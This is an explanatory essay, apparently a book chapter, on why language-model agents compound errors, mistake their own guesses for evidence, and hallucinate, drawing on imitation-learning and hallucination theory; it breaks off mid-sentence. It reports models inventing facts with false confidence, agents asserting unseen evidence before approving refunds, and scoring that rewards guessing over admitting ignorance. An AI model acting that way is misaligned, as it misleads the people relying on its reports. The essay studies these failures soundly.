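Robotics researchers worked on the same problem long before chatbots. In behaviour cloning, they record what an expert does in each situation and train a model to predict the expert's next action. Predicting text is a special case in which the expert is the author, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The number of steps, H, is the length of the text.

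Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of H. Let ε be the imitator's error rate in situations that the expert encounters, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost over H steps, π* is the expert and π̂ is the imitator. The reasoning is short. The imitator makes its first slip somewhere in the run with probability at most Hε. After the slip it may be in a situation that no recording covers, and at worst it gets every remaining step wrong, which is up to H steps. Multiplying the two gives H²ε.

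An imitator with a 0.1% error rate on the expert's path could average up to 10 wrong steps in a 100-step task. If someone put it back on that path after every step, it would average only 0.1. Without this correction, doubling the task to 200 steps raises the maximum average from 10 to 40.

Some problems come close to the ceiling. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction, which may be wrong. For the same error rate and length, the formula for his example gives about 4.7 mistakes on average, 47 times the number expected from the training error.

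Ross and colleagues saw this happen in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A person drove, and a simple program learned to steer from the recorded images. Training on more of the person's laps didn't reduce the falls, because a good driver's laps all look much the same and rarely show how to get back from the edge. They had similar trouble with Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator would end up pressed against an obstacle and stay there, since it had never seen the expert in that position.

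Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Record the expert and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator act, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

In the racing game, each round of data collection covered one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With another method that also let the imitator influence the training data, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

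With DAgger, the extra loss grows in proportion to uHε, plus a constant, instead of H²ε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitators reached, and u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If a wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as H and DAgger loses its advantage. For example, an expert can still resolve a case after a failed search for an order, but may not be able to after a payment to the wrong person.

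The same paper includes a test closer to language, in which a program reads handwritten words one letter at a time. Treating each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Using the previous letter as a clue raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is modest because the program identifies each letter mostly from its own image, so misreading one does little harm to the next. Errors compound more when more of a system's input results from its own earlier actions, as happens with an agent working on a long task.

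Pretraining has no equivalent of step 3. The documents are fixed, and nobody asks the people who wrote them how they would continue a text in which the model has already made a mistake. Some kinds of later training, particularly reinforcement learning, do include situations that the model gets itself into, but they supply a score instead of an expert's answer.

### A bound that doesn't depend on length

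*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the H² result does not imply that learning from fixed recordings is inherently fragile on long tasks when models are trained with the log loss, the usual score for language models. Researchers had commonly drawn that conclusion about learning from fixed recordings in general.

The older argument is based on the error rate at each step and the worst case after each error. Foster and colleagues compare whole runs instead. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator and the expert go through exactly the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is therefore the same in the imitator's runs as in the expert's, so recordings of the expert are enough to learn from. Unfamiliar situations can arise only after the first disagreement, and if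 few runs contain a disagreement, it doesn't matter much how badly things go afterwards.

Log loss suits this approach because the log losses of all the tokens in a document sum to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the entire document. The model with the lowest total log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded documents most probable.

Foster and colleagues measure the difference between imitator and expert by the squared Hellinger distance:

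$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{o}\left(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2$$

The sum covers every possible complete run o. P(o) is the probability that the imitator produces that run, and Q(o) is the probability that the expert does. The result is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same run. Their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

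Π is the class of models that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of models in it. The number of independently recorded runs (documents, for text) is n, and δ is the chance, chosen in advance, that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail. The theorem requires Π to contain the expert, meaning that some setting of the model reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. H doesn't appear in the bound.

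Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out what this implies for quality. Let r be any score between 0 and 1 for a finished piece of work, such as 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - D_H$$

where 𝔼 is the average score, for the imitator on the left and the expert on the right. Suppose the logarithm in the bound comes to 1,000 and there are a million recorded examples. The squared distance is at most 2 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.002, so the distance is at most about 0.045. If the expert gets 95% of refunds right, the imitator gets at least 90.5% right, whether a case takes 50 tokens or 50,000. Halving the possible shortfall would take four times as many examples. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and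 colleagues prove a tighter limit of four times the squared distance, which here is 0.008.

This is consistent with LeCun's algebra, but it means e doesn't have to stay the same as answers get longer. If the imitator departs from the expert in at most 1% of whole runs, then its average error rate over 1,000 tokens can be at most about one in 100,000 per token. The rate can fall as H rises because longer recordings contain more examples to learn from.

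Task length can still matter through the other terms, however. If a task needs a separate set of rules for each step, the logarithm of |Π| grows with H. Transformers avoid this by using the same weights at every step. The score r also has to cover the whole task, so if every step can lose up to one point, the total possible loss rises with the number of steps.

The logarithm is a bigger problem in practice. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. The bound would guarantee a distance of 0.045 only with about 11 trillion documents. In his 2026 slides, LeCun says a typical large model trains on 30 trillion tokens, which would leave fewer than three tokens per document. Counting every setting is crude, since many of them produce almost identical behaviour, and subtler measures of complexity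 can give much smaller numbers. But Foster and colleagues leave finding the right measure for general classes of models as an open problem. For today's models, the theorem shows that length alone needn't cause failure, but it doesn't provide a usable error rate.

### Walkers, spaceships and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training a new network to imitate an expert network of the same design, which ensured that the class of models contained the expert. They varied the length of the task and measured how far the imitator's reward fell short of the expert's, scaling rewards so that the expert's average didn't grow with length.

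In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk to the right by moving its joints, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, the shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly, which the researchers attribute to the extra data in longer recordings. In a simple driving game where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, the imitator did slightly worse on longer routes.

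In the test closest to writing text, a small language model received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to finish it so that every bracket closed in the right order. For example, "([" needs "])", not ")]". Here the shortfall clearly grew with length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings are harder to close, so the class of models has to be larger to contain an expert at the task. As a check, they measured the size of the expert network's weights, a rough indicator of complexity, and found that it grew with length in the bracket task and much less in the driving game.

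That explanation fits the theory, but it is only limited reassurance for people building agents. Longer jobs are usually harder, although walking for longer is an exception. A refund case that takes 500 steps probably involves more orders, more rules and more to remember than one that takes 50.

They also checked whether the training score predicts performance. During one training run of the walker, a lower log loss on recordings kept back for testing was closely correlated with a higher reward. When they trained the walker on squared error instead, models with nearly the same test score earned quite different rewards. Singhal and colleagues found a weaker connection for coding agents, but that prediction was harder because the models went through further training between the score and the test.

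### When no available model is exactly right

Real models can't reproduce everyone who has written on the internet. They are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters matches the process that generated the data. This can happen because the network is too small, or because the demonstrator acted on information that the model doesn't receive. The racing program in Ross and colleagues' experiment was probably misspecified, since it steered by a weighted sum of pixel colours, and no choice of weights is likely to match a person's driving. That would explain why more laps didn't help it, although under Foster and colleagues' theorem more data should improve performance.

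One might hope that if some available model is nearly right, training will find one that is also nearly right. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that training on the log loss can fail to do this. In their construction, the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance from the expert of at most ε² (ε here measures the mismatch and is no longer an error rate), but the model with the lowest log loss has one of at least the order of

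$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon^2 H)$$

If ε is 0.01, the best available model loses at most one percentage point of quality. At a length of 1,000 tokens, ε²H is 0.1, so, ignoring constant factors, training may pick a model at a distance of about 0.3. By 10,000 tokens, ε²H is 1 and the guarantee is no longer useful, even though a model that loses at most one percentage point is still available.

A made-up example shows how a model with a lower log loss can write less like the authors in long documents. The first of two models matches the authors perfectly on 9,999 documents out of 10,000. On the remaining, unusual document, it gives each token about 150 times too little probability, which adds 5 to the log loss of every token in that document. Averaged over all documents, the penalty is 0.0005 per token. The second model is slightly wrong about every token, for a penalty of 0.0004, so training on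 the log loss selects it. Its errors are hard to notice over 100 tokens, but they accumulate, and by 10,000 tokens its documents are clearly unlike the authors' own. The first model would have written like the authors nearly every time, at any length.

Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues found practical adjustments that keep the growth in squared error roughly proportional to H, whereas with plain log loss it can be arbitrarily large. They also proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token has growth of at least that order in the worst case. This limit also applies to the training objectives in DAgger and similar methods, so querying the expert more doesn't remove it.

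The data contain enough information to avoid the growth in error with length. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator does so by comparing models on whole sequences, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also studied a simplified family of language models in which training adjusts only the final layer of weights. Even for this family, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the growth. For models with only two possible tokens, they found a way to reduce it by any fixed factor using more computation.

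These worst-case results show that bad cases exist, but not whether ordinary text is one of them. Foster and colleagues' bound still holds, with a small addition that doesn't grow with H, if the best available model is close to the expert by a stricter measure, the χ² divergence, which heavily penalises giving far too little probability to something the expert does. This is hard to check for text from the internet because it depends on how well the model handles the rarest things people write. In practice, developers measure how an agent's success changes with length.

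### Which situations, and whose behaviour

Even when the model class contains the expert, the bound is an average over contexts from the same source as the training examples. A context is whatever the model starts from, such as a customer's first message. A squared distance of 0.002, as in the refund example, allows the agent to behave completely differently from the expert in one context out of 1,000. If gift card requests made up one in 1,000 training examples, the agent could mishandle all of them and still satisfy the bound. In a shop where half the customers pay by gift card, it would then fail half the time.

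LeCun makes a related argument about unusual prompts. Fridman had suggested that training might push a model towards the truth, because true statements are common in its training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are too varied to cover. For example, he said, replacing a few words of a question with words from another language could turn a good answer into nonsense. LeCun and Manyika return to this "long tail" of questions outside the training set in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation. This objection is stronger than the one based on the formula (1 − e)^n because it needs no assumption about how errors accumulate. Models do often cope with prompts unlike any they have trained on, but the evidence for this comes from testing them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

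A customer who wants an undeserved refund can also try unusual wordings until one works, and those messages no longer come from the same source as the training data. The same mismatch arises when the shop changes its return policy or its tools. For agents, the theorem assumes that the surroundings respond to each action as they did in the recordings.

The guarantee also compares the imitator only with the expert, and Foster and colleagues don't assume that the expert is any good. In pretraining, the expert is whoever wrote each document. If the writers' work on some topic scores 0.6 on average, a model within 0.045 of them is guaranteed only 0.555, though it could do better. When a document begins like a fraudulent email, a perfect imitator continues the fraud, because that is what the writer would have done. In his Harvard slides, LeCun listed among the models' weaknesses that they "mimic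 behaviors from the training set".

Most people who wrote the text in pretraining data were not doing anything like the agent's job, and Singhal and colleagues noted that these data contain almost no records of agents at work. We therefore can't infer how often a model will refund the right order from a bound on how closely it imitates forum posts and news articles.

Developers can choose better experts for later training, such as careful support workers, which makes the comparison much more useful, but recordings of their work are expensive. With 10,000 recordings and the same logarithm of 1,000, the distance could be as large as 0.45, so a model trained on workers who are right 95% of the time is only guaranteed to be right 50% of the time. Starting from a pretrained model should help, because it already favours sensible continuations and has less left to learn. Calculating a better guarantee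 would require showing how far pretraining narrows the range of models that later training might produce.

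## Why can a perfect predictor still make a poor agent?

The failures in the last section came from imperfect prediction, caused by too few recordings, a class of models that did not include the expert, or a loss function that favoured the wrong model. But even if a model gave every possible next word exactly the probability with which people write it, an agent built on it could still act badly. There are two reasons for this, and more data of the same kind would not fix either. The people in the data may have known things that the recordings leave out, and they may have been worse than the agent at finishing what they started.

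### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, explained the problem of missing knowledge with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

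Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that the player opens, and o what the player finds. The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty:

$$P(o=\text{prize} \mid a=1) = \sum_{\theta} P(o=\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta \mid a=1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

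The vertical bar means "given that". The sum covers both places the prize could be. P(θ = 1 | a = 1) is 1 because this expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

Now the model plays by predicting what the expert would choose, which means picking a box at random. If it picks box 1, the same formula as before gives a probability of 1 that the prize is there, as it would for box 2 if the model picked that. The true probability is one half, because a random pick carries no information about where the prize is. The model treats its own guess as if someone who knew the prize's location had made it, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

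A million more recordings wouldn't help, because they would all show an expert finding a prize. The guarantee for imitation in the last section doesn't apply either, because it depends on the surroundings responding to each action as they did in the recordings. The imitator opens each box exactly as often as the expert does but wins half as often.

### Seeing an action and choosing one

A shop's record that a worker approved a refund is good evidence that the parcel came back, but approving a refund yourself is no evidence of this. Statisticians call the first case conditioning and write it P(o | a), the probability of o after seeing that someone took action a, for whatever reasons they had. They call the second intervening and write it P(o | do(a)), the probability of o when something sets the action to a regardless of those reasons.

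An intervention cuts the link from θ to the action and keeps the link from the action to its result. The pick therefore leaves the probabilities for θ where they were:

$$P(o=\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(o=\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The only change is that P(θ) replaces P(θ | a). But making it requires knowing that the prize's location influenced the expert's choice, and the recordings don't contain that information. A model trained only to predict the sequence learns P(o | a).

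What an agent observes after acting is still ordinary evidence, but it doesn't always correct a bad guess quickly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five levers, on which the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best lever pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other given lever, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator also treats its own pull as an expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together, the pull and the loss double the odds, so the imitator ends up more confident in lever 3 than it was before it played.

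In one simulated run, an imitator that conditioned on its own pulls chose lever 3, a bad one, in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In a second run it settled on another bad lever, and in a third it happened to settle on the best. In three other runs, the imitator treated its pulls as interventions. It tried more levers early on, and in the last five rounds of each run, 15 in total, it chose the best lever 14 times. Six runs alone prove little, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

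### A guessed author

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a language model that is asked about a research paper. The model has no information about who wrote it and picks "Maxwell" at random. The name is now part of the text from which the model predicts the next words. People who name a paper's author have usually looked it up, so the model treats the name as good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and may go on to describe Maxwell's other work.

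For a refund agent, the same mistake can cost money. A support worker writes "I can see that your parcel reached us on Tuesday" while looking at a warehouse screen that doesn't appear in the transcript. A model trained on such transcripts can write the same sentence without seeing any screen. Workers who wrote it nearly always then approved the refund, so the model's best prediction is that an approval comes next here too.

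### Three cards

Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur without hidden facts, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A game that opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and a game that opens with a diamond but includes a heart later always loses.

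The training data come from players who choose at random. After opening with a diamond, such a player wins only by choosing two more, which has a chance of ¼. After a heart the chance is ½. To get good play out of a model trained on these games, a developer can ask what players did in games they won. One design, the Decision Transformer, does this with a marker for the desired result at the start of the sequence. (Telling a chatbot to answer as an expert would is a looser version of the same trick.) Among the winning games, the share that opened with a diamond is

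$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

So an agent that follows the model's predictions opens with a heart two times out of three. The prediction is correct, since most winners in the data did open with a heart. But the agent would win every game it opened with a diamond, because the only winning games it could then imitate are those with two more diamonds. It usually avoids that opening because random players usually lost after it. Overall, the agent wins two-thirds of its games.

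This generally makes the agent too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row. A coding agent might avoid a ten-step redesign because most programmers who attempted one did it badly, even if the agent could complete every step.

### Learning from its own results

Both failures arise because the data record what happened when somebody else acted. To fix this, Douglas and colleagues let the model act, record its actions and their outcomes, and train it on those records. In the box game, half of the new recordings show a frog. The model's picks were independent of the prize's location, so P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are both ½ in these data. Ordinary prediction therefore gives the right answer without anyone revealing the hidden fact to the model.

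The card game takes longer. Each round of retraining multiplies the probability of an action by the chance that the current agent wins after taking it, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Working this through gives:

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Model asked for winning play | 1/3 | 67% |
| After 1 round of retraining | 1/2 | 75% |
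| After 2 rounds | 2/3 | 83% |
| After 3 rounds | 4/5 | 90% |
| After 4 rounds | 8/9 | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges on a best possible policy. Their proof assumes a finite number of situations, actions and steps, and a reward that the player either gets or doesn't get at the end. It also requires every action to start with a probability above zero, because a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied. Finally, the model must learn the new probabilities exactly in each round, which real training only does approximately.

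They tested the idea on two small games. In one, a player flips switches to open a padlock with a 15-bit code. Ten bits were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew all 15. A small transformer trained on their games learned the ten fixed bits and then, after flipping some of the last five, predicted that the lock would open. Training it on its own attempts cut a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chances from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining had reduced its false confidence but couldn't supply the five missing bits. Imitating the experts had still helped, since a model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time.

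The other game was noughts and crosses. They trained a model on every possible game, asked it for winning play against random opponents, and retrained it twice on the results. Counting a draw as half a point, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. A perfect player would score close to 1. Their measure of incoherence fell after one round and rose again after the next. That rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees improvement on the measure only in the long run, but it means the experiment can't show that reduced incoherence caused the better scores.

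Ortega and colleagues had proposed a more demanding fix, in which an expert who can see the hidden fact says what the right action would have been at each point in the model's own games. This resembles DAgger, a robotics method in which an expert says what to do in situations the imitator gets into. DAgger becomes unnecessary if the imitator can predict the expert perfectly, but when the expert knows something the imitator doesn't, even the best imitator still needs such corrections.

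The recorded results have to be real. If developers train a model only on its own text, the training treats the model's guesses as data and reinforces them. In a small example, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) retrained models on their own answers to addition problems, and repeated exposure to wrong answers reinforced the errors.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this remedy on language models in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. At each step of an expert's recorded session, they had the model propose other actions, carried them out, and trained it to predict what happened. They then trained it on the expert's actions as usual. This beat pure imitation in all eight environments. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, success rose from 35.9% to 40.8% on τ-bench, the source of the refund case, and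 from 47.3% to 58.6% on a simulated shopping site. They also had the model write explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any results, and training on those explanations lowered success on the shopping site to 25%. These results fit the theory, although the model may simply have benefited from learning more about how each environment works.

### Do language models take their own word for it?

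The cleanest test so far is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, either showing its earlier answer or replacing it with "xx". Seeing the earlier answer gave the model no new information. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. With the answer visible, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, and it never changed its answer unless someone disagreed. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) concluded that the confidence models express in words depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether it is correct.

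This looks like self-delusion, except that the effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. A model that treated every statement as coming from an informed writer should have relied on that answer too. Kumaran and colleagues instead suggest a drive for self-consistency. Perhaps the two are related, since people seldom contradict themselves from one line to the next, and a good predictor of their text wouldn't either. But attributing an answer to someone else doesn't always protect a model. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered hard science questions, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation, including mistakes by the user.

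An agent's own reasoning can mislead it in the same way. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added one sentence to an agent's reasoning, claiming that a second look at the grid showed its second-choice move to be correct. The agent switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or above. Some trust in earlier reasoning is sensible, because the model doesn't need to redo a sum it has already worked out from facts it can see, but a guess looks the same in the text as a result like that.

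*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how a history of mistakes affects a model's accuracy. The model had to keep a running total, looking up one number per turn in a list it could see. The researchers replaced some of its earlier totals with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse after one with errors. The wrong totals didn't hide any information about the task, but they suggested that whoever was doing the sums was bad at them, and a good predictor would predict more mistakes. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to predictor-policy incoherence, though it doesn't test whether a model avoids good plans because it predicts that it would botch them later.

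Sinha and colleagues found no such decline in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason before each answer, even when every earlier total was wrong. We would expect this if learning from results repairs the problem. But these models also didn't look back at their earlier totals, and deleting the history helped ordinary models too, so the training may not be the full explanation. Reasoning also doesn't always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with the draft than without one, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without a draft.

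Larger models do better in some cases. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a lever game much like Ortega and colleagues', with a history of random pulls in which one action appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. The history listed the rewards, so a better model could use them. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own results halved this tendency from 70% to 35% when there were few repetitions, but it stayed strong when there were many.

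The small games correctly predict that large models often give their own earlier words more weight than they deserve. But the games are a poor guide to the size of the effect, which varies with the model, its training and who appears to be speaking.

### When the context gives the facts away

Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the context already reveals what the expert knew. If a label on the box shows where the prize is, the model's choice gives it no further information, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it give the same answer. Schmied and colleagues found support for this in their lever game, where they also trained a model to imitate a standard algorithm that chooses levers using only the visible record of pulls and rewards. The model did about as well as the algorithm.

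Having the facts in the context isn't always enough, because the model also has to find and use them. Kumaran and colleagues made up 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still answered only 76% of the questions correctly, and it stuck to its visible answers about as much as before. In a much easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even. When they showed it a wrong answer as its own, it dropped that answer about three-quarters of the time.

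Developers can sometimes remove the gap in knowledge. A shop can give its refund agent the same warehouse screen that its workers use. In robotics, a simulated teacher often knows more than the robot will. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) instead hides the extra information from the teacher, so that the teacher learns behaviour the robot can copy.

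Later training can also reopen the gap. One way to improve a language model is to show a copy of it extra material, such as hints towards the solution, and train the original to imitate the copy's reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the more extra material the copy received, the shorter and more confident its reasoning became. The original then learns to reason in the same brief, confident style, even though it has to work without the hints.

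## Does pretraining make false statements unavoidable?

An agent can mistake its own guess for evidence only if it guesses instead of saying that it doesn't know. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model tried three times and gave a different wrong date each time.

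False statements in the training data explain some of the false statements that models generate. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining pushes a model towards hallucination even if its data contain no errors. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor has to assign them some probability. When the model generates one, it makes up the person, the lunch and the day, so the sentence is almost certainly false.

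### Judging an answer and producing one

The 2025 paper turns this into a general inequality by comparing two tasks. One is to produce a valid answer. The other is to look at an answer and judge whether it is valid, which ought to be easier. Any language model can be used as a judge:

1. Take a question with |V| valid answers and |E| plausible but false ones. For a birthday, |V| is 1 and |E| is 364.
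2. Build a test in which half the answers are valid ones from the source of the training data and half are false ones picked at random.
3. Count the model as accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise.

Let err_judge be the share of this test that the model gets wrong, and err the share of false answers when it generates its own. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

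If the numbers differ between questions, the theorem uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model gives answers that it would accept and how often those answers occur in the data. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much probability to the accepted answers as a group, scaling all their probabilities down would lower its log loss, so training favours that change.

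Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data, and the model always gives the right date for everyone else. For the people missing from the data, it can do no better than give every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The wrongly rejected dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, about 19.9%.

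The proof uses the same reasoning. The model assigns a low probability to 20% of the answers in the data, so if it is calibrated, it also produces low-probability answers 20% of the time. Very few of the possible low-probability answers are true, and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of that 20% must be false.

A model with gaps in its knowledge has to stop matching its training data to avoid false answers. If the model says "I don't know" about the unknown people, it makes no errors. The theorem still holds because δ has risen to 0.2, since the answers in the data always give a date and the model now declines a fifth of the time. Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model learns to give them about as often as they appear in the data, which may be less often than it should.

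### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common the facts missing from a training set are without listing them, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. When you remove a random statement from a large collection of birthday statements, the rest won't mention that person if the removed statement was the only one about them. So if 20% of the statements are the only ones about their subject, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. Kalai and colleagues call this share of statements the singleton rate, s.

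The singletons themselves are in the data, and a model may well have memorised them. They matter because their number indicates how much else is out there that the data left out. For facts that follow no pattern, with N training examples, any learning method at all satisfies the following with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a calibrated model, the floor on the rate of false statements is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose rate would be at most about 20.1% here, so the floor can't be raised much. With only 100,000 examples, the third term alone is 33 percentage points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

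More data may not lower s. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of collection, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows. A web-scale corpus will contain obituaries and town meeting minutes that nobody ever repeated.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is narrower than the title of their 2023 paper suggests, and they warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem covers models that are still calibrated to their training data, and questions from the same source as that data. It sets no minimum rate of false statements about capital cities, which appear many times in the data, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules.

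### Objections

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though several writers have argued that no language model can avoid it. They give the trivial counterexample of a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would be nearly useless as a chatbot.

*Innovation* (2026) examines what the original framework means by a fact. The framework defines a fact as anything the source of the documents could produce, with no separate standard of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. Even a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination, which would be odd. The 2025 version had already addressed part of this problem by classifying answers as valid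 or false without reference to the data, assuming only that the data contain no false answers. It also adds questions and the option of declining to answer.

The theory has more trouble explaining invented book and article titles. Authors advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training data. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and models should get titles right, but made-up references were among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database would. They give the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since the model processes text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. These explanations are plausible, and the general inequality covers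 such cases, but only after someone has measured how badly the model distinguishes true statements from false ones. The singleton rate gives a minimum error rate in advance, but real models' error rates can be far higher.

### Why the guessing survives later training

Developers don't want the finished model to match its training data in this respect, and they have ways to prevent it. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala interpret this loss of calibration as a side effect of reducing hallucinations. Yet finished models still make things up, and the second half of the 2025 argument is that the tests developers use to compare models are to blame.

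Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns zero, so a model gets the highest average score by always guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave little or none. One of the nine is SWE-bench, a test of software agents, which gives a failed repair the same score as "I couldn't fix this".

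Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the price in the question. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if

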